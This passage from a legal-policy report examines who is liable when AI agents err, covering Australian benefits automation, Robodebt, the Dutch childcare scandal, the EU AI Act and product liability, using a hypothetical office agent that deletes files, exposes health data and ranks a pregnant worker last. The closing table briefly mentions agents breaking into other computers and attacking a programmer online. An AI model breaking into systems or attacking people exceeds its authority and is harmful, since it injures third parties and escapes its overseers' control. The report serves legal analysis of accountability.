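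### Letters, payments and closed files

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent work through its case files overnight, and no official looks at the results before they take effect. No statute deals with the agent.

| What the agent does | Under the majority's test | Under Kerr's test |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a man that he need not repay A$4,000 | The agency can probably still demand the money | The waiver stands unless the agency has a lawful way to correct it |
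| Stops a woman's payments | Nobody has lawfully stopped them, so the agency still owes her the money | The agency has made a decision, which she can challenge |
| Closes an application as incomplete | The application is still open, and a court can order the agency to decide it | The agency has refused the application, and the applicant can challenge that |

The majority's test is not always worse for the citizen. The woman could argue that the agency had no legal basis for stopping her payments. But she needs the money this week, and the cheap and familiar remedy is an appeal to a tribunal, which normally requires a decision to appeal against. The man who received the letter is in a worse position, because he may already have spent the A$4,000.

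The authority also controls the evidence. The tax office won partly because its official testified about what he had and hadn't considered. If an agent handled the whole case, the authority can show that no official considered it.

A court could distinguish *Pintarich* because the Hobart official never meant the letter to deal with the interest, whereas an agency that sets up an agent to decide claims does intend the results to count. The majority also accepted that their definition might not suit every issue. Kerr's approach still suits agents better, since it doesn't depend on an official's thoughts, but a statute is the most reliable solution.

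### A statute that lets a computer form a state of mind

Australia's parliament passed such a statute covering the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) on 19 August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026). The scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026 (Parliamentary Library, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026).

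The act lets the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and form "a state of mind". The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the law treats what a program does under such an arrangement as the chief executive's own action. The agency would therefore struggle to argue, as the tax office did, that nobody had decided anything. Existing rights of appeal continue, and when the agency has to send a notice, it must mention that a computer program took the action.

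Before a program can make any judgement, the chief executive must set out circumstances that the program can check objectively and the outcome that always follows from them. All other cases go to a human. For example, a program could approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. Such a program is closer to a checklist than to an AI agent. A language model that reads a therapist's report and judges whether a support is reasonable would not be following fixed rules, so the act doesn't seem to authorise it to decide.

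An agent could still, without special authority, read the report and recommend an outcome to an official. But Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that officials tend to follow such recommendations, and cited research suggesting that they often lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has a little over two minutes for each.

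In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission on the bill as first introduced, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that they knew of no precedent in Australian law for this automation of discretion. By 2024 federal statutes contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, often without safeguards. Brennan and colleagues would generally allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. Administrative law normally forbids an authority to apply a fixed policy without considering whether the case deserves an exception. Senate committees check bills on automation for this problem, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026).

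The list of sections open to automation is short so far and mostly concerns payment claims, though the minister can extend it unless parliament objects. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, so a program that got one in 10,000 wrong would produce about 66 wrong results daily. The chief executive can replace a wrong result, but Brennan and colleagues reasonably wanted ordinary officers to have that power too.

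### Why nobody stopped two benefits scandals early

One person's appeal does little for others if the agency keeps making the same mistake. Two scandals, neither involving an AI agent, show how long that can go on.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, divided evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits for the second half, when she earned nothing. The system would attribute A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she was unemployed, and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

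The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that the scheme had cost the government A$565 million more than it saved.

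The Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If parents couldn't document a small part of their costs, it often made them repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 could owe all of it because of a missing €200 receipt. The authority also used a risk model to choose whom to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the following month. Officials then estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected.

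| Body | What it saw | Why the practice continued |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's appeals tribunal | Debts with no legal basis, from 2017 | It published no rulings at this level, and the department neither appealed nor changed course |
| Australia's Ombudsman | Unfair and confusing treatment, in 2017 | He didn't rule on whether the scheme was lawful, and officials misled his office |
| Australia's privacy regulator | The matching of tax and benefits data | It supervises how agencies handle data, not whether a debt exists |
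| Dutch National Ombudsman | Harsh treatment of 232 families, in 2017 | He could only make recommendations |
| Dutch Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases | Individual appeals | It upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019 |
| Dutch data protection authority | Discriminatory use of nationality data | It reported in July 2020, after most of the harm |

The Australian tribunal ruled correctly early on, but each ruling helped only one person. The department could also end a case that threatened the scheme by giving in. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. Deanna Amato continued her case even after getting her money back, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. Legal aid lawyers ran both cases. Without those lawyers, a government willing to cancel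 every contested debt might have kept the scheme going for years.

In the Dutch case, the Council of State had all the power it needed but misread the law, and it later apologised. More power would therefore not have been enough. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, but that fine moved money from one part of the state to another, and the parents needed a separate compensation scheme.

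The two scandals are only partly examples of a gap. Administrative law forbade Robodebt from the start. The law failed because nobody applied the tribunal's answer to the other cases, and more legislation alone would not have fixed that failure of enforcement. But one recent amendment would at least have helped. Under the 2026 disability act, the agency must notify people of a debt and explain why it exists, and participants have 28 days to respond before the agency decides whether to recover the money, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026).

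### A company supplies the system

Both governments ran their own schemes, but an authority can also buy an agent from a company. The authority then owes the citizen reasons for the agent's decision, but the company may be the only one that can give them. As Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out, an organisation that adopts an AI system has rarely made all the important choices about it.

Houston's school district used software from SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a rating. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He reasoned that SAS could keep its secret, but the district might then have to stop using the ratings for dismissals. The district settled and stopped using them that way.

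A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about SyRI, a government system that looked for likely benefits fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model, and the court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. But authorities do not always lose when a system is secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score that a company calculated by a secret method, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the judges received warnings about its limits.

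In the Houston and SyRI cases, the claimants sued the public body. Suing the supplier is harder. Under the state action doctrine, the US Constitution's guarantees of fair procedure and equal treatment bind government, but they bind a private company only in limited situations, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only government performs or acts jointly with officials. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that private nursing homes were not state actors when they moved patients to cheaper care, even though the state paid for most of the patients. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), it held that a private doctor under contract to a prison was a state actor, because the state owed prisoners medical care and had delegated that duty to him.

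A company whose agent decides benefit claims in a state's name resembles the prison doctor, while one that only licenses software to the state is more like an ordinary supplier. The difference matters for compensation, because US states are largely immune from damages claims in federal court. A claimant could get a court order to stop the state using the agent, but might have nobody to sue for the rent she couldn't pay in the meantime.

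Contracts can also give a supplier a reason to refuse people. Since January 2026, the US Medicare programme, which insures older people, has hired technology companies to check requests for certain treatments in six states with the help of AI. The companies earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay. A clinician has to review each refusal, which is a useful safeguard, but the clinician works for the same company.

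### Human rights duties and private companies

The European Convention on Human Rights avoids part of this problem. In *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment at a private school, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. States also have positive duties to protect people, such as the one Finland breached in the case of the false dating advertisement. So if a contractor's agent wrongly cuts off a disabled man's home care, he may have a claim in Strasbourg against the state for failing to supervise it, but he has none there against the contractor.

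National courts might not treat the contractor as a public body either. British law applies Convention rights to private companies with "functions of a public nature". In 2007 the House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that a private care home was not performing such a function, even when it cared for an 84-year-old woman whose place the city council had arranged and largely paid for. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the next year but left the test in place for other contractors.

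Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should check whether they are contributing to human rights abuses and help to remedy those they cause, and states should supervise the companies they hire for public services. The principles would cover an agent's supplier well, but they are not binding. A victim can quote them in a complaint but can't sue under them.

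The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it. It applies equally to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. The negotiators compromised on this because some governments didn't want to bind the private sector. A state must provide effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but national security is exempt, and the convention has no court of its own. The convention would help the man who lost his home care mainly by obliging the state to keep enough information about the contractor's system for him to contest the result.

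### Articles 27 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives some of these duties to whoever deploys the system. Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who will be affected, what harm is likely, how humans will oversee the system, and what people can do if something goes wrong. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects her.

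| | Article 27: impact assessment | Article 86: explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance | Any deployer that makes the decision |
| What the citizen receives | Nothing directly | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Which systems | The Act's list of high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure | The same |
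| Whom it leaves out | Most private deployers, including ordinary employers, and all developers | People affected by uses not on the list; developers owe them no explanation |

Article 27 of the EU AI Act deals with contracting out better than the constitutional rules do, because it binds private companies that provide public services. But the deployer carries out the assessment itself. It must send the result to a regulator but need not wait for approval, even if it has found serious risks. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation even when an official took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. But the Article 86 right does not apply where other EU law already provides one, and an explanation doesn't reverse the decision.

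The list of high-risk uses covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so it probably covers the Dutch risk model. It doesn't include ordinary tax administration, so an agent that wrote a letter like the one Pintarich received would fall outside both articles. Robodebt might not have counted as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, such as dividing a year's income by 26.

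An agent built on a language model would clearly count as AI, but it might not be able to comply with the Act. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A benefits office that wants to use an agent should therefore ask the supplier for a record of each step and each change of model. Like the hiring rules, Article 27 now applies only from December 2027. Article 86 will probably be of little use before then, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

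### Agents in government and Australia's reforms

Most public bodies that have adopted agents use them to help staff or guide citizens. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration offered agents to all its employees for work such as reviewing product applications and planning inspections. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for its public website, starting with advice for job seekers. Clear examples of agents that decide individual cases on their own are hard to find.

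That may partly reflect poor disclosure. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that Australia's information commissioner checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on it.

Simpler software already causes problems that agents could make worse. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has sorted older Australians into funding levels for care at home, and the assessors who enter the data cannot override it. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by spring 2026, and the Ombudsman is investigating. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but as of July the lower house had not.

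In another case, parliament gave officials discretion in 2022 over whether to cancel certain job seekers' benefits, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. The Ombudsman found in 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments this way, and Brennan and colleagues cite his conclusion that the cancellations were unlawful. An agent told about the new law might have handled this better than the old software, but it might also have exercised the discretion that parliament had given to officials.

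From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and companies must describe their significant automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). The woman whose payments stopped could learn from such a policy that the agency uses software for decisions like hers, but not why it stopped her payments. The privacy regulator's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (OAIC, 2026) lists administrative, anti-discrimination and freedom of information law as related requirements, so she may need to use several of them to get an answer.

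The Robodebt Royal Commission wanted the government to consider one consistent legal framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about automation and would let humans override the results, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). The government is unlikely to support it. More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said the department was still consulting on a framework.

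## A victim seeks compensation under EU law

One fault in an agent can cause several kinds of loss. Suppose a woman in Germany works for an engineering firm on a temporary contract. The firm lets its staff keep a private folder on their work laptops. In January 2027 it subscribes to a newly released office assistant agent with a fault that makes it ignore the "private" label on folders. The firm tells the agent to free up disk space, share project files with the team and rank four temporary employees for a permanent job.

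The agent deletes 3,000 of the woman's family photographs and copies a letter from her midwife into a folder that 30 colleagues can open. Because the letter mentions her due date, the agent also ranks her last for the job. Her manager had intended to offer her the job, but he follows the ranking.

| Loss | Product liability, against the developer | GDPR, mainly against the firm | Equality law, against the firm |
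|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Yes, mainly the cost of recovering them | Possibly | No |
| Health data | Only if she becomes ill as a result | Yes | No |
| Permanent job | No | Possibly | Yes |

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of damage even if the manufacturer was careful. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the software runs on a laptop or in the cloud. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. If the language model inside the agent is defective, the woman can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the agent's, even though her employer bought the agent.

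However, information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't defective even though a reader was injured by following its health column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer of a chatbot that gave the same advice could rely on that ruling, but this would be much harder for the developer of an agent that deletes files, because the software itself does the damage.

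A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer can't escape liability by warning users that agents make mistakes, or by excluding liability in its contract. A developer that designs an agent able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers may try to use this defence because nobody can predict everything an agent will do, but they have known for years that agents sometimes delete the wrong files. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

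### Proving the defect

The woman has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents a plausible claim, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. Reed Smith points out that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries. A developer in those countries might find it harder to withhold test results than Workday did in California.

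The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

An agent that empties a folder marked "private" may well count as an obvious malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. If the case is so technical that the victim still faces "excessive difficulties", she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

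*Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the Swedish and Finnish drafts leave out the word "excessive", which would make the last presumption easier to use. Courts may have to decide whether the omission is lawful, because the directive generally bars member states from giving victims more or less protection than it does.

### What deleted photographs are worth

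The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used even occasionally for work, but it excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work. If the woman had used one of her photographs in a presentation to a client, she could lose her claim for that photograph, but she could still claim for a damaged camera that she used both at work and at home.

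If she has a free backup, she has probably suffered no financial loss. If a recovery service charges her €1,400, she can claim the whole amount. Under the new rules, victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Her claim is weaker if nobody can recover the photographs. They had no market price, and the directive leaves compensation for non-material losses, such as grief, to national law. German law generally compensates these losses only in listed cases, including bodily injury. She could therefore receive €1,400 if she gets the photographs back but nothing if they are permanently lost, unless losing them makes her ill.

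### Which agents the directive covers

Which directive applies depends on when the developer put the product on the market. As first published, the new directive applied to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to apply to those put on the market before that date. Read literally, neither directive covered a product put on the market on 9 December itself. According to Reed Smith, a correction has since changed the new directive to cover products put on the market after 8 December.

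An agent that was already on sale stays under the old rules until its developer modifies it substantially. An update can count as a substantial modification, for example if it makes the agent riskier and changes what it does in a way the developer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. So a victim of an older agent may first have to argue about its update history. Under the old rules, it was disputed whether software alone was a product.

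Member states must have the directive in national law by 9 December. The German Bundestag adopted its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Under the Court of Justice's case law, an Austrian victim can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. She could ask an Austrian court to interpret the current statute in line with the directive, but that statute defines a product as a physical thing or energy. She could also sue Austria for implementing the directive late, but that would be a slow way to recover €1,400.

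### The losses the directive leaves out

In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council state that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination, should not by themselves trigger liability". The woman therefore can't claim the wages she lost because the agent ranked her last, since no injury, property damage or data loss led to them. If a defective agent overheated her flat and made her ill, she could claim the wages she lost while off sick.

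The directive leaves her rights under other laws intact, so the result depends on what those laws provide.

### Compensation for the midwife's letter

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The firm is the controller and would be the main defendant. The agent's developer is probably a processor, which is liable only if it broke a processor's own duties or departed from the firm's instructions. The victim could at least argue that it did, because the agent ignored the folder settings.

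The leading case is *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023). The Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to estimate people's political preferences. One man was offended by the party it had linked him to and claimed €1,000, although the company had not shared the estimate with anyone. The Court of Justice held that compensation requires actual damage, not just a breach, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

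Later cases deal with what counts as damage. In 2023, in a case about hackers who published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count. But in 2024 it ruled on an electronics shop that had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour. The Court held that if nobody had read the papers, the risk of misuse was purely hypothetical and didn't entitle the customer to compensation. So the woman should find out whether any of her 30 colleagues opened the letter.

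A 2025 case, *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), is closer to hers. A bank employee mistakenly sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The Court held that negative feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves that he had them and that the breach caused them.

The firm can avoid paying only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In 2024 the Court held that a company can't prove this simply by showing that an employee had ignored its instructions. Blaming software that the company chose itself seems unlikely to be a stronger defence.

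Compensation is often small. In a November 2024 case about data copied from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that losing control over data is damage in itself, but suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. A victim whose medical information reached colleagues should receive more, though perhaps not enough to justify a lawsuit on its own.

She should also rely on Article 82 for her other losses. Family photographs are personal data, and their accidental destruction breaches the GDPR if it results from poor security. She could therefore claim for her distress at losing them, which German product liability law probably wouldn't compensate. If the firm unlawfully used her health data to choose whom to hire, her lost wages could also count as financial damage. Courts haven't settled how far Article 82 applies in cases like this, but it comes closer than any other rule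 to covering all three losses.

### Compensation for the lost job

Equality law deals with the job more directly. In *Dekker* (C-177/88, 1990), a Dutch training centre wanted to hire a woman but turned her down because she was pregnant and its insurer wouldn't reimburse her sickness benefits. The Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, and that the employer's liability can't depend on proof of fault.

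This matters because German law compensates lost wages only if the employer was at fault. The firm might argue that it had bought a reputable product and couldn't have known about the defect. The woman has a strong answer in *Dekker*, and a German court should interpret the statute in line with that judgment. German law doesn't require fault for non-material harm, such as the humiliation of being rejected.

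EU law also requires the compensation to be adequate. In 1984 the Court rejected a German rule under which a woman turned down for a job because of her sex could recover only her travel expenses, in her case 7.20 marks. In 1997 it allowed Germany to cap compensation at three months' salary, but only for applicants who wouldn't have got the job even without the discrimination. If the permanent job pays €3,500 a month, that cap is €10,500, but the woman could claim more if her manager admits he had planned to choose her. It is unsettled how many months of lost wages German courts would award.

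Time may be a bigger problem than money. A German claimant normally has only two months to demand compensation in writing. The Court of Justice accepted this limit in 2010 on condition that the two months don't start before she knows about the discrimination. She would learn that she hadn't got the job well before she learnt why, and she might miss the deadline while looking for evidence. She has three years to bring her product liability claim, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

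She can't make this claim against the agent's developer, because the developer wasn't her employer. The firm could try to recover the money from the developer under their contract, but software contracts often cap such claims at about a year's fees. The firm can't use the Product Liability Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it.

### A loss of money alone

In a variation on these facts, the agent leaves the photographs and the letter alone but moves an email from another company to the spam folder. The email contains a better job offer, which expires before the woman sees it. She has a weak GDPR claim at best and no claim under equality law, because the agent revealed nothing, destroyed nothing and did not take her pregnancy into account.

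After that, she depends on national rules about fault, which vary widely. German law makes people liable for carelessly harming listed interests, such as health and property, but generally not for causing purely financial loss. She would need a contract with the developer, and she has none, so German law probably doesn't cover her loss. French law requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, including purely financial loss. Her main difficulty there would be proving who was careless and that the carelessness lost her the job.

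A contract doesn't guarantee compensation either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes. The directive's ban on excluding liability applies only to the kinds of damage the directive covers, so it doesn't prevent this.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove. EU Law Analysis (2023) explains that courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, while the burden-of-proof rules would have applied to all AI systems.

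The main rule was a presumption about causation. The woman in France would first have had to prove that the developer had breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, for example by releasing an update without the required tests. She would also have had to show that the breach probably influenced the agent's behaviour and that she lost the job because of that behaviour. The court could then have presumed that the missing tests led to the agent's behaviour, which is the hardest link for an outsider to prove. For an AI system that isn't high-risk, the court could have made this presumption only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. The developer could have rebutted the presumption.

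The proposal would have made claims easier to prove, but it wouldn't have created a new right to compensation. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* describes it as filling gaps that product liability law left, such as discrimination, but it would have helped only victims who already had a claim under other law. In Germany the woman would still have had no claim against the developer over the expired job offer, because German law wouldn't have recognised her loss.

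The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Parliament's consumer protection committee called the law premature and unnecessary that May, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). National law therefore still governs fault-based claims.

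### The calls to bring it back

After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face revived the debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a plenary session on 22 October 2026. Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. But the new directive already treats software like a charger, and if a faulty charger merely made someone miss a job interview, its manufacturer wouldn't be liable under the directive either.

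She has a better argument about testing. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service in the EU, so the directive wouldn't cover many internal tests. Hugging Face couldn't have claimed compensation under it anyway because it is a company. Some of the bills before the US Congress would cover such incidents.

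Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers are falling behind. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also repeatedly said that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But the Act gives the woman no right to compensation. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, points out that a fine can punish a company without compensating the victim.

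Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a more practical reason for the withdrawal, citing "a big reluctance" among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). It is also reasonable to wait and see how courts use the new product liability rules, which don't apply until next week. But those rules don't cover pure economic loss or discrimination, so waiting won't reveal much about either.

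Reviving the old proposal would mostly help victims prove their claims. A July 2025 study for Parliament went further and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Strict liability could help when an agent ranks job candidates, which is a high-risk use, but probably not when it loses an email. To close that gap, legislators would have to make AI developers liable to strangers for purely financial loss. Many legal systems avoid such a rule for other products because one mistake can cost thousands of people money.

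### What insurers cover

The directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance, and businesses that do buy it usually need different policies for different losses.

| Loss | Policy that might pay |
|---|---|
| Photographs | The developer's product liability policy, if it covers software and data |
| Health data | The firm's cyber policy |
| Permanent job | The firm's employment practices policy |
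| Expired job offer | None, if nobody is legally liable |

These divisions largely match those in the law, and a company can easily have one policy but lack another. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' existing cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

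Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove claims involving generative AI from general business liability cover. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional policies, covering any claim based on the use or development of AI. A small developer with such a policy might go bankrupt if its agent wiped the folders of 10,000 people. The victims would then have valid claims under the directive but nobody to collect from. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require it.

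Other insurers sell special cover for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not cover the woman's losses, because her employer's agent had its fault from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, insures agents that have passed its audit, which at least gives developers a reason to test them.

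Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so it mostly reproduces the gaps in the law. If the woman has no claim over the expired job offer, the developer's insurer pays nothing. Insurance does help when she has a good claim against a company that couldn't otherwise afford to pay. Her own legal expenses insurance, which is common in Germany, could also make it worthwhile to sue over a few hundred euros.

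## Which gaps agents widen, and whether they look for them

The German employee who lost a job offer to a spam folder probably gets no compensation, because German law doesn't recognise her kind of loss. Victims in the other six cases face different obstacles, and the table lists the main unsolved problem in each case.

| Case | Bound party? | Triggering act? | Recognised harm? | Enforceable? | Type of failure |
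|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool may reject older applicants more often (US) | Plausibly the vendor | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, applicants lack the records | Enforcement |
| A shopping agent books the wrong weekend (EU) | The agent's provider | Doubtful, depends on what it promised | Depends on national law | Yes, if there was a breach | Uncertainty |
| A sales agent charges a 70-year-old €12 more (EU) | The shop | Yes, a higher price | No, EU equality law doesn't cover age in shops | – | Gap, except in some countries |
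| An agent attacks a volunteer programmer online | The operator | Yes | Doubtful if the attack is only opinion | Only once someone identifies the operator | Enforcement |
| A developer's agents break into other computers | The developer | Doubtful, hacking law requires intent | Doubtful for purely financial loss | Doubtful | Uncertainty, plus a gap in the duty to tell the victim |
| An agency's agent waives a debt by letter (Australia) | The agency | Doubtful, perhaps nobody made a decision | Yes | Only if there was a decision | Uncertainty |
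| An office agent hides a job offer (Germany) | The developer | Yes, a defect | No, purely financial loss | – | Gap |

Only the higher price and the hidden job offer are complete gaps, and legislators knew about both. EU governments have failed since 2008 to agree on protection against age discrimination in shops, and the Product Liability Directive deliberately excludes purely financial loss. A court could settle much of the uncertainty in the shopping, break-in and debt cases without a new statute. The job applicants and the programmer mainly need evidence or a name.

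### Which gaps would exist without agents

We can test what agents contribute by replacing the agent with a person and checking whether the victim does any better. A shop assistant who charged pensioners €12 more would break no EU equality law either. German law would generally still not compensate the woman if an acquaintance had carelessly thrown away the job offer. People wrote anonymous attacks long before software could. The tax office's letter to Joseph Pintarich came from an ordinary template in 2014.

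The break-in is different because hacking law would have applied if an OpenAI employee had done it on purpose. The flight is also different because a human travel agent would normally owe the customer a duty to book what she asked for, while a software provider may have promised much less.

In the hiring case, software may even help the applicants. They could not jointly challenge the decisions of fifty recruiters at fifty companies, because the recruiters have no practice in common. If the companies all use one scoring tool, applicants can challenge its use as a single practice, provided they can get the data.

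Agents created few of these gaps, but they can make rare problems common. The majority in *Pintarich* assumed that such cases would be rare, but that assumption would be unsafe if an agency's agent sent 10,000 letters a night that no official had read.

### What agents change

An agent's work often passes through several companies. Nannini and colleagues point out that if a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the EU AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer each have their own duties. This can make it hard for a victim to prove which company was at fault. Suppose four companies contributed to an agent and each has a 25% chance of having caused the fault. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would find against none of them, although one of them is certainly responsible. The Product Liability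 Directive avoids much of this problem by letting the victim claim full compensation from the agent's manufacturer, but only for the kinds of damage it covers.

The absence of a person at the moment of decision matters most for rules about states of mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many areas of law rely on concepts such as intent that don't transfer easily to AI. Courts have sometimes found a substitute. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The platform wanted to undo the trades, arguing that the side that gained must have known of the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, found that he hadn't foreseen such a mistake, and let the trades stand. This approach works less well for an agent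 built on a language model than for a program with fixed rules, because the agent's developer may never have considered anything like the act in question.

Some legal protections grow stronger when no human makes the decision. If an employer takes its recruiters out of hiring decisions, for example, applicants gain rights under Article 22 of the GDPR that they didn't have before.

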